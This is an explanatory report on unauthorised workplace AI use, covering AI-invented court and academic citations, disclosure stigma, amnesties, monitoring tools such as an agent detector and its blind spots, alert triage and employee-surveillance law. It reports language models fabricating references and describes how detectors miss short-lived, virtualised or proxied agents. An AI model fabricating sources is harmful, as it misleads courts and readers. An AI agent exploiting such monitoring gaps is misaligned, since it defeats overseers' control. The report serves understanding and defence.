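In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, one lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and a colleague signed the resulting brief, which cited court decisions that did not exist. The colleague had read the brief for style but had not looked up the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them and told the court. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

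A similar failure occurred in 2025, in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department about a computer system for penalising welfare recipients. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited works that don't exist, including a book credited to an academic he knew. Deloitte repaid part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a generative AI model. The department said that the report's recommendations were unaffected.

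In both cases, the outsiders had a reason to check or knowledge of the field that the internal reviewers lacked or did not use. The airline's lawyers had to read the cited cases to answer them, and stood to gain if the cases were wrong. Rudge knew the field well enough to find a strange book title suspicious. The colleague who signed the brief, however, trusted the person who wrote it. A reviewer can catch invented references by looking them up, without being able to recognise AI prose.

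Specialist reviewers often don't look up citations either. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them. Three or more reviewers had passed each of those papers. GPTZero sells detection software and benefits from the publicity, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so this claim is easier to trust than a vendor's estimate of how much text is AI-written. Some citations blended several real papers and had believable titles, so a reviewer skimming the reference list would be unlikely to notice them.

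### Does review catch bad output, or AI use?

Reviewers may be catching bad work, and so notice AI only when it has done the work badly. The Victorian court report fits this explanation, since its faults made the legal officer suspicious. The Reading exams fit it too, since the AI answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students' and gave markers little to criticise.

In a more careful test at ICML, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to reviewers under the ban, and compared them with the papers that stayed under the looser policy. Area chairs rated the reviews under the looser policy very slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5, when they should have rated them lower if AI assistance made reviews visibly worse. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of those reviewed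 under the looser policy. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, which may explain part of their higher rating. Many reviewers under the ban also used models, so the experiment understates any difference between AI-assisted and unassisted reviews. But an area chair who looked only for poor work would have had little reason to suspect the AI-assisted reviews.

The inference still gives review too much credit, because reviewers miss a lot of bad output. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which someone inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 reviews identified it. The 53 NeurIPS papers are another example. Reviewers catch the errors they check for, which may be very few.

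In another respect the inference is too harsh. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study identified AI articles by their vocabulary and structure, without needing a factual mistake. Some people do this unprompted at work. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a model had written some of the reviews of his submission to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and asked for help on social media. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram then analysed all 75,800 reviews at the conference and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector it used, and its figure does not show whether Neubig was right about his own reviews. But his suspicion led to an examination that the conference had not carried out itself.

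Bad output is also weak evidence of AI use. People wrote careless reports and cited the wrong sources long before ChatGPT, which made the Victorian case files hard to judge. An invented reference is stronger evidence than clumsy prose, but it does not show who used the model or whether the organisation had allowed it.

ICLR built its response to the reviews around this uncertainty. The organisers used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews people should look at first, and said they would act only where a senior reviewer found concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. This protects people from being penalised because a detector was wrong. But a reviewer who breaks ICLR's rules by not disclosing AI use is unlikely to be penalised if the review is accurate.

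Not investigating good work is reasonable if the organisation restricts AI to protect quality. But NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading unpublished papers to AI tools because doing so breaches confidentiality. A reviewer who uploads a paper commits the same breach whether the review is excellent or nonsense, and nobody reading an excellent review has a reason to ask about the upload.

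## Do employees report their own or their colleagues' unauthorised use?

Employees know when they have used an AI tool, and their colleagues often know too, whereas a reviewer has to infer it from the finished document. An organisation could therefore learn more from its staff than from their output if they spoke up. Many seem to stay quiet, since over half of the employees in the Melbourne survey avoided revealing their AI use. People have different reasons for not admitting their own use and for not reporting a colleague's.

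### What it costs to admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, learning that someone had used AI lowered participants' trust in them. Ober (2025) gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the output.

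The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, and concludes that being upfront may be the better policy. That is good advice for employees who expect to be found out, but those who don't can expect to lose no trust by keeping quiet.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested how using AI affects judgements of competence and effort in four experiments with 4,439 participants. They published their hypotheses and methods beforehand. In the first experiment, described by Dolan (2025) in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier and less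 competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone they had used the tool.

Their fears were justified. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a person or from no one, and they rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. In the third, 1,718 people chose whom to hire for a task, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. The fourth found no penalty when the task was digital and clearly suited AI. All the participants were judging strangers online, and Reif notes that the penalty may be weaker for a colleague with an established reputation.

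The evidence from software engineers is closer to a real workplace. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, asked 1,026 engineers to judge the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment and gives the effect as *d* = -0.31. This is a drop of 0.31 standard deviations, which would move an otherwise average author to about the 38th percentile. Nearly all of the effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI (*d* = -0.46, against -0.02 among those who had).

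Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty persists where almost everybody uses AI. Of the 447 Microsoft engineers in their study, 97.8% used AI to generate code. The engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. The AI label made no detectable difference to how competent the author seemed (*d* = -0.07), and the result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. The same engineers did rate code lower when it was labelled as a junior author's work, so the method could detect bias.

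This result calls for caution because most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. They also did not register the study in advance or check how many reviewers noticed the label. But Butler's result agrees with the earlier experiments in that people who use AI themselves penalise it less or not at all. Schilke and Reimann, however, found that a favourable view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly.

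The penalty can also change what people do when money is at stake. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's opinion influenced who would get a better-paid second job. Workers changed their answer to match the AI in 26.2% of cases when the evaluator could see how often they did so, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator saw only their accuracy. Their accuracy was also lower when the evaluator could see this, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. The AI was part of the job, and the workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy, so they were giving up permitted help to avoid looking dependent on it.

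In all of these experiments the person admits to using AI but not to breaking a rule. An employee who admits to unauthorised use risks the same loss of standing and possibly disciplinary action as well.

### Why keeping quiet usually pays

An employee who saves two hours a week with an unapproved chatbot keeps that benefit whether or not anyone knows. If she tells her manager, she will probably lose some standing and have to stop using the tool, and she may face discipline. If she says nothing, she may never face any consequences, but they will be worse if someone finds out, because being caught damages trust more than confessing does.

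If an employee would suffer harm *D* from admitting unauthorised use and harm *H* from being found out, and the chance of being found out is *q*, then the expected harm of keeping quiet is *q* × *H*. The employee is better off admitting it only when *q* exceeds *D*/*H*.

Suppose an employee would lose 6 points by admitting unauthorised AI use (1 for lost standing, 3 for discipline and 2 for losing the tool) and 10 points by being found out. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effects of different policies.

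| What the organisation does | Cost of admitting | Chance of discovery above which admitting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes anyone who admits it | 6 | 60% |
| Promises not to punish those who admit it | 3 | 30% |
| Also lets them keep the tool or gives them a good substitute | 1 | 10% |
| Also treats AI use as normal, so that little stigma remains | 0.2 | 2% |

ICML caught about 17% of the reviewers who broke its ban, even with the help of hidden marks. At that rate, admitting is the better choice only in the last two rows. If the chance of being caught were 6%, the share of AI-written exam scripts that the Reading markers flagged, admitting would be the better choice only in the last row. A promise not to punish is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself where discovery is rare.

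People don't make this calculation explicitly, and they often misjudge the chance of discovery. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, conducted 41 interviews with freelancers and surveyed 200 freelancers and 145 clients. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the work alone. Clients rated their own ability to recognise it at 3.11 out of 5, just above the midpoint.

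Freelancers most commonly revealed AI use only when a client asked, although by this calculation they should disclose more if they overestimate the chance of discovery. One worker assumed that clients could tell, and took their saying nothing as "a silent 'yes'". Staff may therefore treat a manager's failure to notice AI use as permission.

Some staff don't think they have anything to confess. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who saw using AI as efficiency rather than concealment so long as the finished product was adequate, though they were more careful when a message had to sound like them. They told an AI interviewer things they kept from their managers and clients. Similarly, 165 reviewers made admissions in the ICML survey because it was anonymous. People will often talk about their AI use to someone who cannot penalise them for it. An anonymous survey shows an organisation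 how common the practice is, but not which documents or data were involved.

A ban can make people hide their use more carefully. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that five of the eight participants whose companies prohibited generative AI had used it secretly. Three participants had used personal laptops to protect themselves. Eight people are too few to estimate a rate, and these participants had more to lose than most people by giving up a tool that helped them keep pace with sighted colleagues.

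### Why colleagues seldom say anything

Colleagues are well placed to notice unauthorised AI use because they know how a person usually writes and works, whereas a reviewer may see only one document. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), one interviewee said they could tell when the "own work" of colleagues they knew came from AI. But the interviewees also found other people's AI use a socially delicate subject. Three in five employees in the Melbourne survey had seen or heard of colleagues using AI inappropriately, which indicates roughly how many could report it, but not how many did.

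In the Victorian child protection case, the worker's team knew about the ChatGPT use for months, but the department learned of it only by asking. The department had no rule on ChatGPT, so the team may not have thought there was anything to report. Anyone who had done the same might also have had to explain their own conduct if they reported it.

This last problem is likely to be common. If close to half of employees have broken their organisation's AI policy, many potential informants have done so too. Someone who reports a colleague also gains nothing personally, may damage a working relationship and cannot be sure that the manager will care. Colleagues who disapprove can show it in quieter ways, such as by being less helpful. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people gave less help to coworkers who worked with AI. This disadvantages the coworker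 but does not alert the organisation to unauthorised use.

### What fraud tips and phishing reports can tell us

Fraud at work is a useful comparison because colleagues often see signs of it before the organisation does. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times the share of the next most common method, internal audit. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly 24% of the frauds, compared with about 1% for confessions.

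ACFE's figures are shares of the frauds that somebody found. If another 100 frauds went undiscovered for every 100 known, employee tips would have caught about 12% of all frauds. If another 400 did, the share would be under 5%. The figures therefore show that tips matter relative to other methods of discovery, but not that employees usually report what they see.

I expect tips to uncover a smaller share of unauthorised AI use than of fraud. Fraud takes money from somebody, and most people recognise it as wrong, whereas a colleague who drafts a memo with a chatbot may seem merely efficient. Fraud also gives outsiders a reason to complain, and customers and vendors together supplied nearly a third of the fraud tips. Most AI use has no comparable victim, though outsiders sometimes complain about its results, as the Sydney researcher did when he found invented references in Deloitte's report.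 The comparison with fraud works best for serious cases, such as an employee who uploads client records, where colleagues can see who might be harmed.

Tips also exposed fraud later than surveillance did, typically after it had gone on for 12 months rather than six. An organisation that relied on tips might wait just as long to discover unauthorised AI use, and by then an employee could have pasted hundreds of documents into the tool.

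In a phishing exercise, an employer sends its staff a fake fraudulent email and counts how many report it. Because the employer knows how many emails it sent, it can calculate a true reporting rate. However, a person who reports the email accuses an unknown outsider, often by pressing a button, and doesn't risk damaging a relationship. A good reporting rate for phishing therefore shows that staff know where to send a warning and are willing to do it when they have nothing to lose. It would probably overstate how often they would report a colleague for unauthorised use of a chatbot.

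Employees who have clicked on the fake link are more like shadow AI users, because reporting the email means admitting a mistake. An employer that wants to know whether its staff would own up to AI use would learn more from the reporting rate among these employees than from the overall rate. The comparison is imperfect, because these employees were only careless, whereas shadow AI users usually chose to open the tool.

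### What makes people more willing to report

Clear rules help people recognise what they should report, and rules that permit some AI use seem to encourage honesty. Hwang and colleagues showed freelancers the AI policies that clients had written. The freelancers said they would disclose more readily under policies that encouraged AI use. Clients demanded disclosure more often when they discouraged or prohibited AI, which is when freelancers said they were less willing to disclose.

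A policy that permits AI for "minor" tasks is too vague. Clients uniformly regarded generating ideas as a major task, while many freelancers thought it minor if they used AI only for early brainstorming or final touches. Freelancers also counted drafting emails as minor, but clients thought that depended on the recipient. Two people could follow the same policy in good faith and disagree about whether there was anything to disclose. Naming the permitted tools, tasks and types of data would prevent much of this disagreement, but the list would need regular updates.

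A formal reporting channel also seems to help. In ACFE's cases, the typical fraud lasted 11 months and the median loss was $100,000 at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines may also have better auditors and stricter accounts, so hotlines may not account for the whole difference. Employees who bypass the formal channels most often go to their direct supervisor (32%), so supervisors need to know how to respond to reports of unauthorised AI use. Supervisors who use unapproved tools themselves may not welcome such reports.

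Aviation has the best-known model for protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report safety problems, including their own errors, to NASA, which shares the lessons without the names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule inadvertently and reported it within ten days, but not for deliberate violations.

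With the same exception, a reporting scheme for shadow AI would protect an employee who pasted a client's name into an approved assistant by mistake, or who did not realise that a vendor had switched on an AI feature, but not someone who knew about a ban and used ChatGPT anyway. An organisation that wants to hear from deliberate rule-breakers has to offer them more protection than aviation does.

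People who report their own AI use also need an answer. Freelancers take a client's silence as consent, and an employee who declares a tool and hears nothing for months could reasonably do the same. The organisation would then have a record of the tool but no control over its use. A prompt decision, even a refusal with a reason and an alternative, removes that excuse and shows others that they will get a response if they declare a tool.

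### Do amnesties reward rule-breaking?

An AI amnesty is a period in which staff can declare unapproved tools without punishment. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* argues that employees need a credible reason to come forward, and that an organisation can govern a risk only once it knows about it. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* likewise advises employers to make staff feel safe to disclose. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* cites a survey of 6,000 knowledge workers by the software company Software AG, in which 46% said they would keep using unauthorised tools even if their employer banned them. This advice is based on reasoning about incentives and surveys of intentions, not on data about how many tools staff declared during an amnesty or how they behaved afterwards.

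The main objection is that an amnesty rewards people for breaking the rules. Employees who obeyed a ban worked more slowly for months, while those who ignored it kept the benefits and now escape punishment. Staff may also come to expect another amnesty, and so worry less about breaking the next rule.

How much an amnesty weakens deterrence depends on how well the organisation already enforces its rules. In the invented example, an employee who is found out loses 10 points. If the chance of discovery is 17%, the expected loss from secret use is 1.7 points, which is less than the 3 points an employee loses by coming forward even when the organisation promises not to punish. The amnesty barely weakens deterrence in this case because deterrence was already weak. If the organisation caught 80% of secret users, the expected loss would be 8 points, and an amnesty would cut it to 3. The objection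 is therefore strong for a bank that logs every upload and much weaker for a firm that doesn't know what its staff are using.

Defenders of amnesties reply that an organisation can't make concealed use safe. Victoria's child protection department could not establish what had happened in the case files that looked suspicious, whereas a frank account from the worker would have shown which families' details were at risk. An amnesty would not guarantee frankness. The worker denied entering names even after the use of ChatGPT had come to light, although that was during an investigation, when an admission was dangerous for the worker.

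I think the reply is stronger where organisations find few cases by other means. The experiments show that people are worse off for admitting AI use even when no rule forbids it, and the available estimates of discovery rates are low. An organisation can limit how much the amnesty weakens its rules by offering it once, setting an end date, and excluding harm such as the deliberate disclosure of client data. It should also decide quickly whether to allow each declared tool. In the invented example, forgiveness alone makes admitting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 30%, while forgiveness plus a usable tool lowers that threshold to 10%.

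It is less clear whether staff would come forward in practice. Only about 1% of the Victorian staff who had visited the ChatGPT website answered the chief information officer's email, but the email asked for examples of good use, so the response rate does not show how many would come forward under an amnesty. Unlike most organisations, the department had a list of likely users to compare with the replies. An employer that had such a list before announcing an amnesty could measure what share of those users came forward, then check the logs a few months later to see whether the rest had stopped.

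## What does technical monitoring find, and what is left to the people who read the alerts?

Monitoring software can detect shadow AI use without anyone reporting it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed Australian infrastructure managers, who credited monitoring with most of the shadow AI use they had detected, including uploads of engineering drawings and regulatory submissions. One said the logs showed "a huge volume of documents" going into ChatGPT. The managers could describe only incidents that had been discovered, so their accounts don't show whether monitoring catches most shadow AI use.

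### What each kind of record covers

Network logs are the natural place to look for chatbot use. A gateway between the company and the internet records which sites each device contacts, and software compares them with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, but the software can't identify one that isn't listed. Canale and Soulis point out that a network log doesn't show which program on a laptop made a connection. An approved application and an employee's own script therefore look the same if they call the same AI provider. Laptops outside the office don't appear in the log unless the company has installed extra software on them, and a model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

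Encryption hides what people type from a network log, though not completely. Chatbots send their answers in short fragments of text, and Canale and Soulis cite research that used the lengths of these fragments to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%. An employer who tried this would need special equipment and trained models, would get probabilities that don't identify a particular program or person, and would come close to reading private conversations.

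Data-loss rules scan the content of outgoing files and text for patterns such as a confidentiality label or a client number, and raise an alert when they find one. They detect only the patterns written into them, so they may miss confidential information that an employee summarises in her own words. One of the Australian managers called such tools effective only "to some extent".

Browser controls can warn someone who opens a chatbot, as some of the Australian operators' systems did, or check text before it leaves the page. But they cover only the browsers in which the company has installed them. They are also much better suited to chatbots than to agents, which usually contact a model directly, without a web page.

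Sign-in records show when an employee used a work account to register for an AI service, and expense claims show paid subscriptions. Neither shows a free account opened with a private email address. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools. These records are therefore most useful for finding a team that pays for an unapproved tool, and they probably miss most individual use.

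Monitoring software on the device gives the most detailed view. An inventory of installed programs includes a commercial coding assistant but not a script of a few dozen lines, because the script has no installer. The inventory also doesn't show whether anybody uses the assistant. Microsoft's security software now detects running agents, but only those on a list of named products. Agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud leave no trace on the laptop for this software to detect.

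None of these records deals well with the AI features that vendors switch on inside approved software. One Australian manager said the only notice of such a feature may be "embedded in small text". An employee who uses one on files she is allowed to open would not set off an alert.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't identify an agent

An agent that an employee wrote has no product name to look up, but monitoring can look for what agents typically do, which is keep a connection open to an outside service and run commands on the computer. A lot of ordinary software does the same. For example, when a developer types "npm install" to add a package of code to a project, the computer downloads files from the internet and runs commands to set them up.

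Canale and Soulis give a short proof of this. They describe a running program *p* by its behaviour, β(*p*), which covers the programs it starts and how it connects to the internet. They also describe it by its identity, ι(*p*), which covers the names of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). Any detector that uses only β must give both the same verdict, so if *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, it either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*.

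An agent that asks a model for instructions every few seconds can easily be turned into an ordinary script with the same behaviour by pointing it at a public index of software packages instead.

The proof applies only to the behaviour that a detector measures. Models send their answers in a distinctive stream of small pieces, and a detector that measured this might separate some agents from software that looks similar under a simpler rule. Canale and Soulis accept this and say their result does not rule out better behavioural detectors.

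A connection to an AI provider isn't enough to identify an agent, because a simple chat window makes one too. A detector also needs evidence that the same program acts on the computer. Agent Detector, a free Windows tool built by Canale and Soulis, looks for both. It compares connections with a catalogue of 184 AI service addresses, checks whether the same program runs commands, and adds evidence from installed software, settings and recent use.

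### The test of Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis tested their own detector on one laptop, with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine benign workloads. The AI components were software that doesn't act by itself, such as a script that queries a model but has no tools. Most of the agents were short scripts that contacted a real AI service every few seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The scripts used an invalid key, so the service refused every request and no data left the laptop.

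Three of the benign workloads closely matched the agents' behaviour. Five were ordinary programming tasks, including "npm install". The last was a loop of routine commands that had inherited a setting pointing to an AI service, a case that an earlier version of the detector had wrongly flagged.

Each workload ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned the laptop three times. The researchers compared it with a check for known program names and with two behavioural rules that checked the laptop about once a second. One rule flagged any program that had an encrypted internet connection and had started a shell. The other applied the same test only to general-purpose programs that run scripts. The researchers repeated each test five times, and the table counts a workload as flagged if it was flagged in most of the runs.

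| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Innocent workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs only | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The check for program names could not find anything because none of the synthetic agents was a commercial product. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". The broader rule also flagged a code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop, both part of the laptop's everyday software.

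The behavioural rules reached a precision of about 70% partly because 12 of the 21 workloads were agents. If only 1% of workloads were agents, and the narrower rule flagged agents and innocent workloads at the rates it did here, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because a third of the innocent workloads were twins that no behavioural rule could have told apart from agents.

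Agent Detector's perfect score also needs qualification. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run the detector, it found 11 of 12. It also missed all three agents that did not count towards the score. One reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't in the catalogue, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose activity the detector couldn't read. Including these three lowers the original score to 12 of 15, or 80%.

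### What a periodic scan misses

The detector's main weakness is that it sees only what is happening at the moment it scans. In normal use it scans once an hour, but in the test it scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting. To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. They scanned it 40 times at random moments, and the detector reported it in 15 scans, or 38%. With so few scans, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

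A low detection rate per scan matters less if the agent runs all day. If each hourly scan has a 37.5% chance of catching the agent, and the scans are independent, eight scans have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.625⁸) of catching it at least once. If an employee uses the agent for one hour, there is only one scan, so the chance is 37.5%. Hourly scanning is therefore quite good at finding habitual use but poor at finding a single use, which can be enough to send a client's file outside the company.

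The agent in that experiment used Anthropic's service, which has its own published range of internet addresses. Many other providers share addresses with unrelated websites. The detector identifies these providers from the laptop's temporary record of domain names it has recently looked up. In three runs, Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four such providers for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. The detector identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans, but never after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that opened one such connection in the morning and kept it open.

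Continuous monitoring software would catch short-lived agents and record the names they looked up. Canale and Soulis think it would complement their detector, but they did not test it. It would also produce far more data for someone to store and examine.

The test shows which kinds of evidence fail and why, but not how well the detector would perform across a company. The researchers changed two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results on the same workloads, so some of its successes only confirm that those changes worked. The agents were synthetic, and the innocent workloads left out many other jobs that company computers do, such as data analysis and administrators' automation.

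Nine innocent workloads are also far too few to measure a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sessions would have an 83% chance of flagging none of the nine. In a company with thousands of sessions, a 2% rate would make most alerts false.

### From alerts to confirmed cases

Suppose a firm monitors 10,000 sessions in a month and 100 of them (1%) involve violations. If the software detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 sessions, it raises 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so 31% of its alerts are correct.

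Analysts have time to read half of the 288 alerts. If they pick at random, they read 45 true alerts and 99 false ones. If they then recognise 80% of the true ones, they confirm 36 violations. The software detects 90 of the 100 violations, but the firm catches 36 (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36).

The analysts will also make mistakes about innocent people. If they wrongly uphold one in five of the false alerts they read, they will accuse about 20 innocent users along with the 36 guilty ones.

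These numbers are invented, but they show which improvements are worth paying for. In the next table, analysts can handle 144 alerts a month in every row except the last.

| What changes | Alerts raised | Alerts read | Violations caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 288 | 144 | 36 |
| Detection rate rises from 90% to 99% | 297 | 144 | 38 |
| Analysts recognise 95% of real violations instead of 80% | 288 | 144 | 43 |
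| Detection rate falls to 70%, false alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 120 | All | 56 |
| False alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.5% | 140 | All | 72 |
| The firm doubles its analysts | 288 | All | 72 |

A much better detection rate barely helps, because the extra alerts join a queue that the analysts never finish. Cutting false alarms to a quarter helps as much as doubling the staff. The firm does better even with software that misses 30% of violations, if it wastes less of the analysts' time. This advantage would shrink if the software ranked its alerts well enough for analysts to read the most serious ones first.

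The firm would catch 36 of the 100 violations in monitored sessions. If staff committed another 100 on private phones, it would still catch 36, or 18% of the 200.

### How many alerts can a team read?

One of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that its data-loss rules had fired more than 1,300 times within a month. At five minutes each, reading 1,300 alerts would take about 108 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. If one in ten needed a two-hour follow-up, such as talking to the employee and checking the file's contents, that would add 260 hours, more than twice the reading time.

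The 1,300 events show how large the workload can be, but they don't show that the operator's team was overloaded. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues don't report how many events were real violations or how many anyone opened. The operator could have had a large team, or rules that grouped similar events.

A firm can also get too many correct alerts. One manager in the study estimated that 80% or 90% of people used shadow AI. Where that is true, a rule that flags every visit to ChatGPT will have high precision but be almost useless for finding the few visits that did harm. The Victorian department's list of staff who had visited the site had the same weakness.

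Some organisations get too many alerts to investigate, so they use monitoring to learn which tools staff want, or to start a conversation with them. One manager described telling staff who liked ChatGPT or Claude that they could switch on some of the same models in the approved assistant. This is a sensible use of the alerts, but it leaves the organisation without a count of serious cases.

People also have to decide which alerts matter, and they disagree. Several of the Australian managers played down uploads that contained no customer data, including files they "would rather never be in an outside tool". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that operational documents about water or energy systems can be sensitive for national security. One analyst could open a case on an alert about an engineering drawing, while another could close the same alert.

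### The alerts at CISA

People reportedly acted on automated alerts in the case of Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that soon after joining in May 2025, he asked CISA's information office for an exception to the block on ChatGPT at its parent department, DHS. He then uploaded files, some marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off several alerts. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* adds that the alerts led to a DHS-level review of whether he had exposed federal information.

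Both outlets relay a Politico report that relied on four unnamed DHS officials, so they don't confirm each other. CISA disputes part of the account. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* quotes the agency as saying that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception it had granted to some employees. This shows only that the agency and the officials disagree, though IBTimes UK treats it as disproving the officials' timeline.

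If the officials are right, the case is a good argument for having more than one control. Gottumukkala's exception removed the block on ChatGPT, but the alerts still worked. An organisation that relied only on blocking would have had no check on anyone with an exception. The case also suggests that staff were willing to escalate an alert even about a very senior person.

The alerts did not prevent the disclosure, because the files had already gone to OpenAI when the review began. They also couldn't show whether the official's exception covered the uploads. Somebody had to read its terms and talk to him to find out. Senator Grassley's letter repeats the report that the official went through the uploads with senior DHS officials, and asks for the review's findings and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents.

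The case resembles the one at KPMG Australia, where monitoring detected a partner's upload within about a month. In both, the person used a company or government system, the software detected the upload, and somebody followed it up. Neither case shows how often this happens, because a review of an agency head makes the news, while an alert that an analyst closes by mistake usually leaves journalists nothing to report.

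### Legal limits on watching employees

Employers could catch more by recording everything their staff type, but in many places the law limits this. Canale and Soulis describe the European and French rules, which they consider among the strictest. Under the EU's general data protection regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, usually its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so they need another basis. Consent is seldom valid, because employees can rarely refuse freely.

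The employer must also collect no more data than it needs, tell staff about it, and assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to seriously affect people's rights. Canale and Soulis think any software that scans every laptop every hour should have such an assessment. Even an hourly list of active tools amounts to a record of when a person was working with an agent.

French labour law forbids employers to collect personal information through a device that they haven't told employees about. Companies with at least 50 staff must consult the works council, a body of employee representatives, before they introduce monitoring. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive.

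Agent Detector never reads prompts or files, which helps keep it within the rules. An analyst who receives one of its findings knows which employee ran which agent, but not which documents the agent opened. To learn that, the analyst has to ask the employee or start a more intrusive investigation, for which the employer needs a stronger justification.

Agent Detector also shows a notice to the user of the unapproved tool, who knows what the tool was doing. The notice names the tool, links to the company's AI policy and closes only when the user ticks a box. It returns after every scan until the tool is gone, and an employee who sees it eight times a day may soon tick the box without reading the notice. Canale and Soulis recognise this risk and warn that the logged acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone read the text. They suggest that companies first run the detector without the notice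 to count false alarms. In France, a company would still have to tell its staff about the detector before this trial.

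## Do people who supervise an AI agent catch its harmful or faulty actions?

Analysts who read alerts see an employee's AI use from outside, and usually afterwards. The person who runs an AI agent sets the task, answers the approval prompts and receives the result, so they have the best chance of stopping the agent if it exceeds its authority. Researchers have used seeded tests to measure how often supervisors catch bad actions or results planted among ordinary ones.

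### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would review these actions instead, by default, on its plans for individuals and teams. It supported the change with an experiment on how well people review them.

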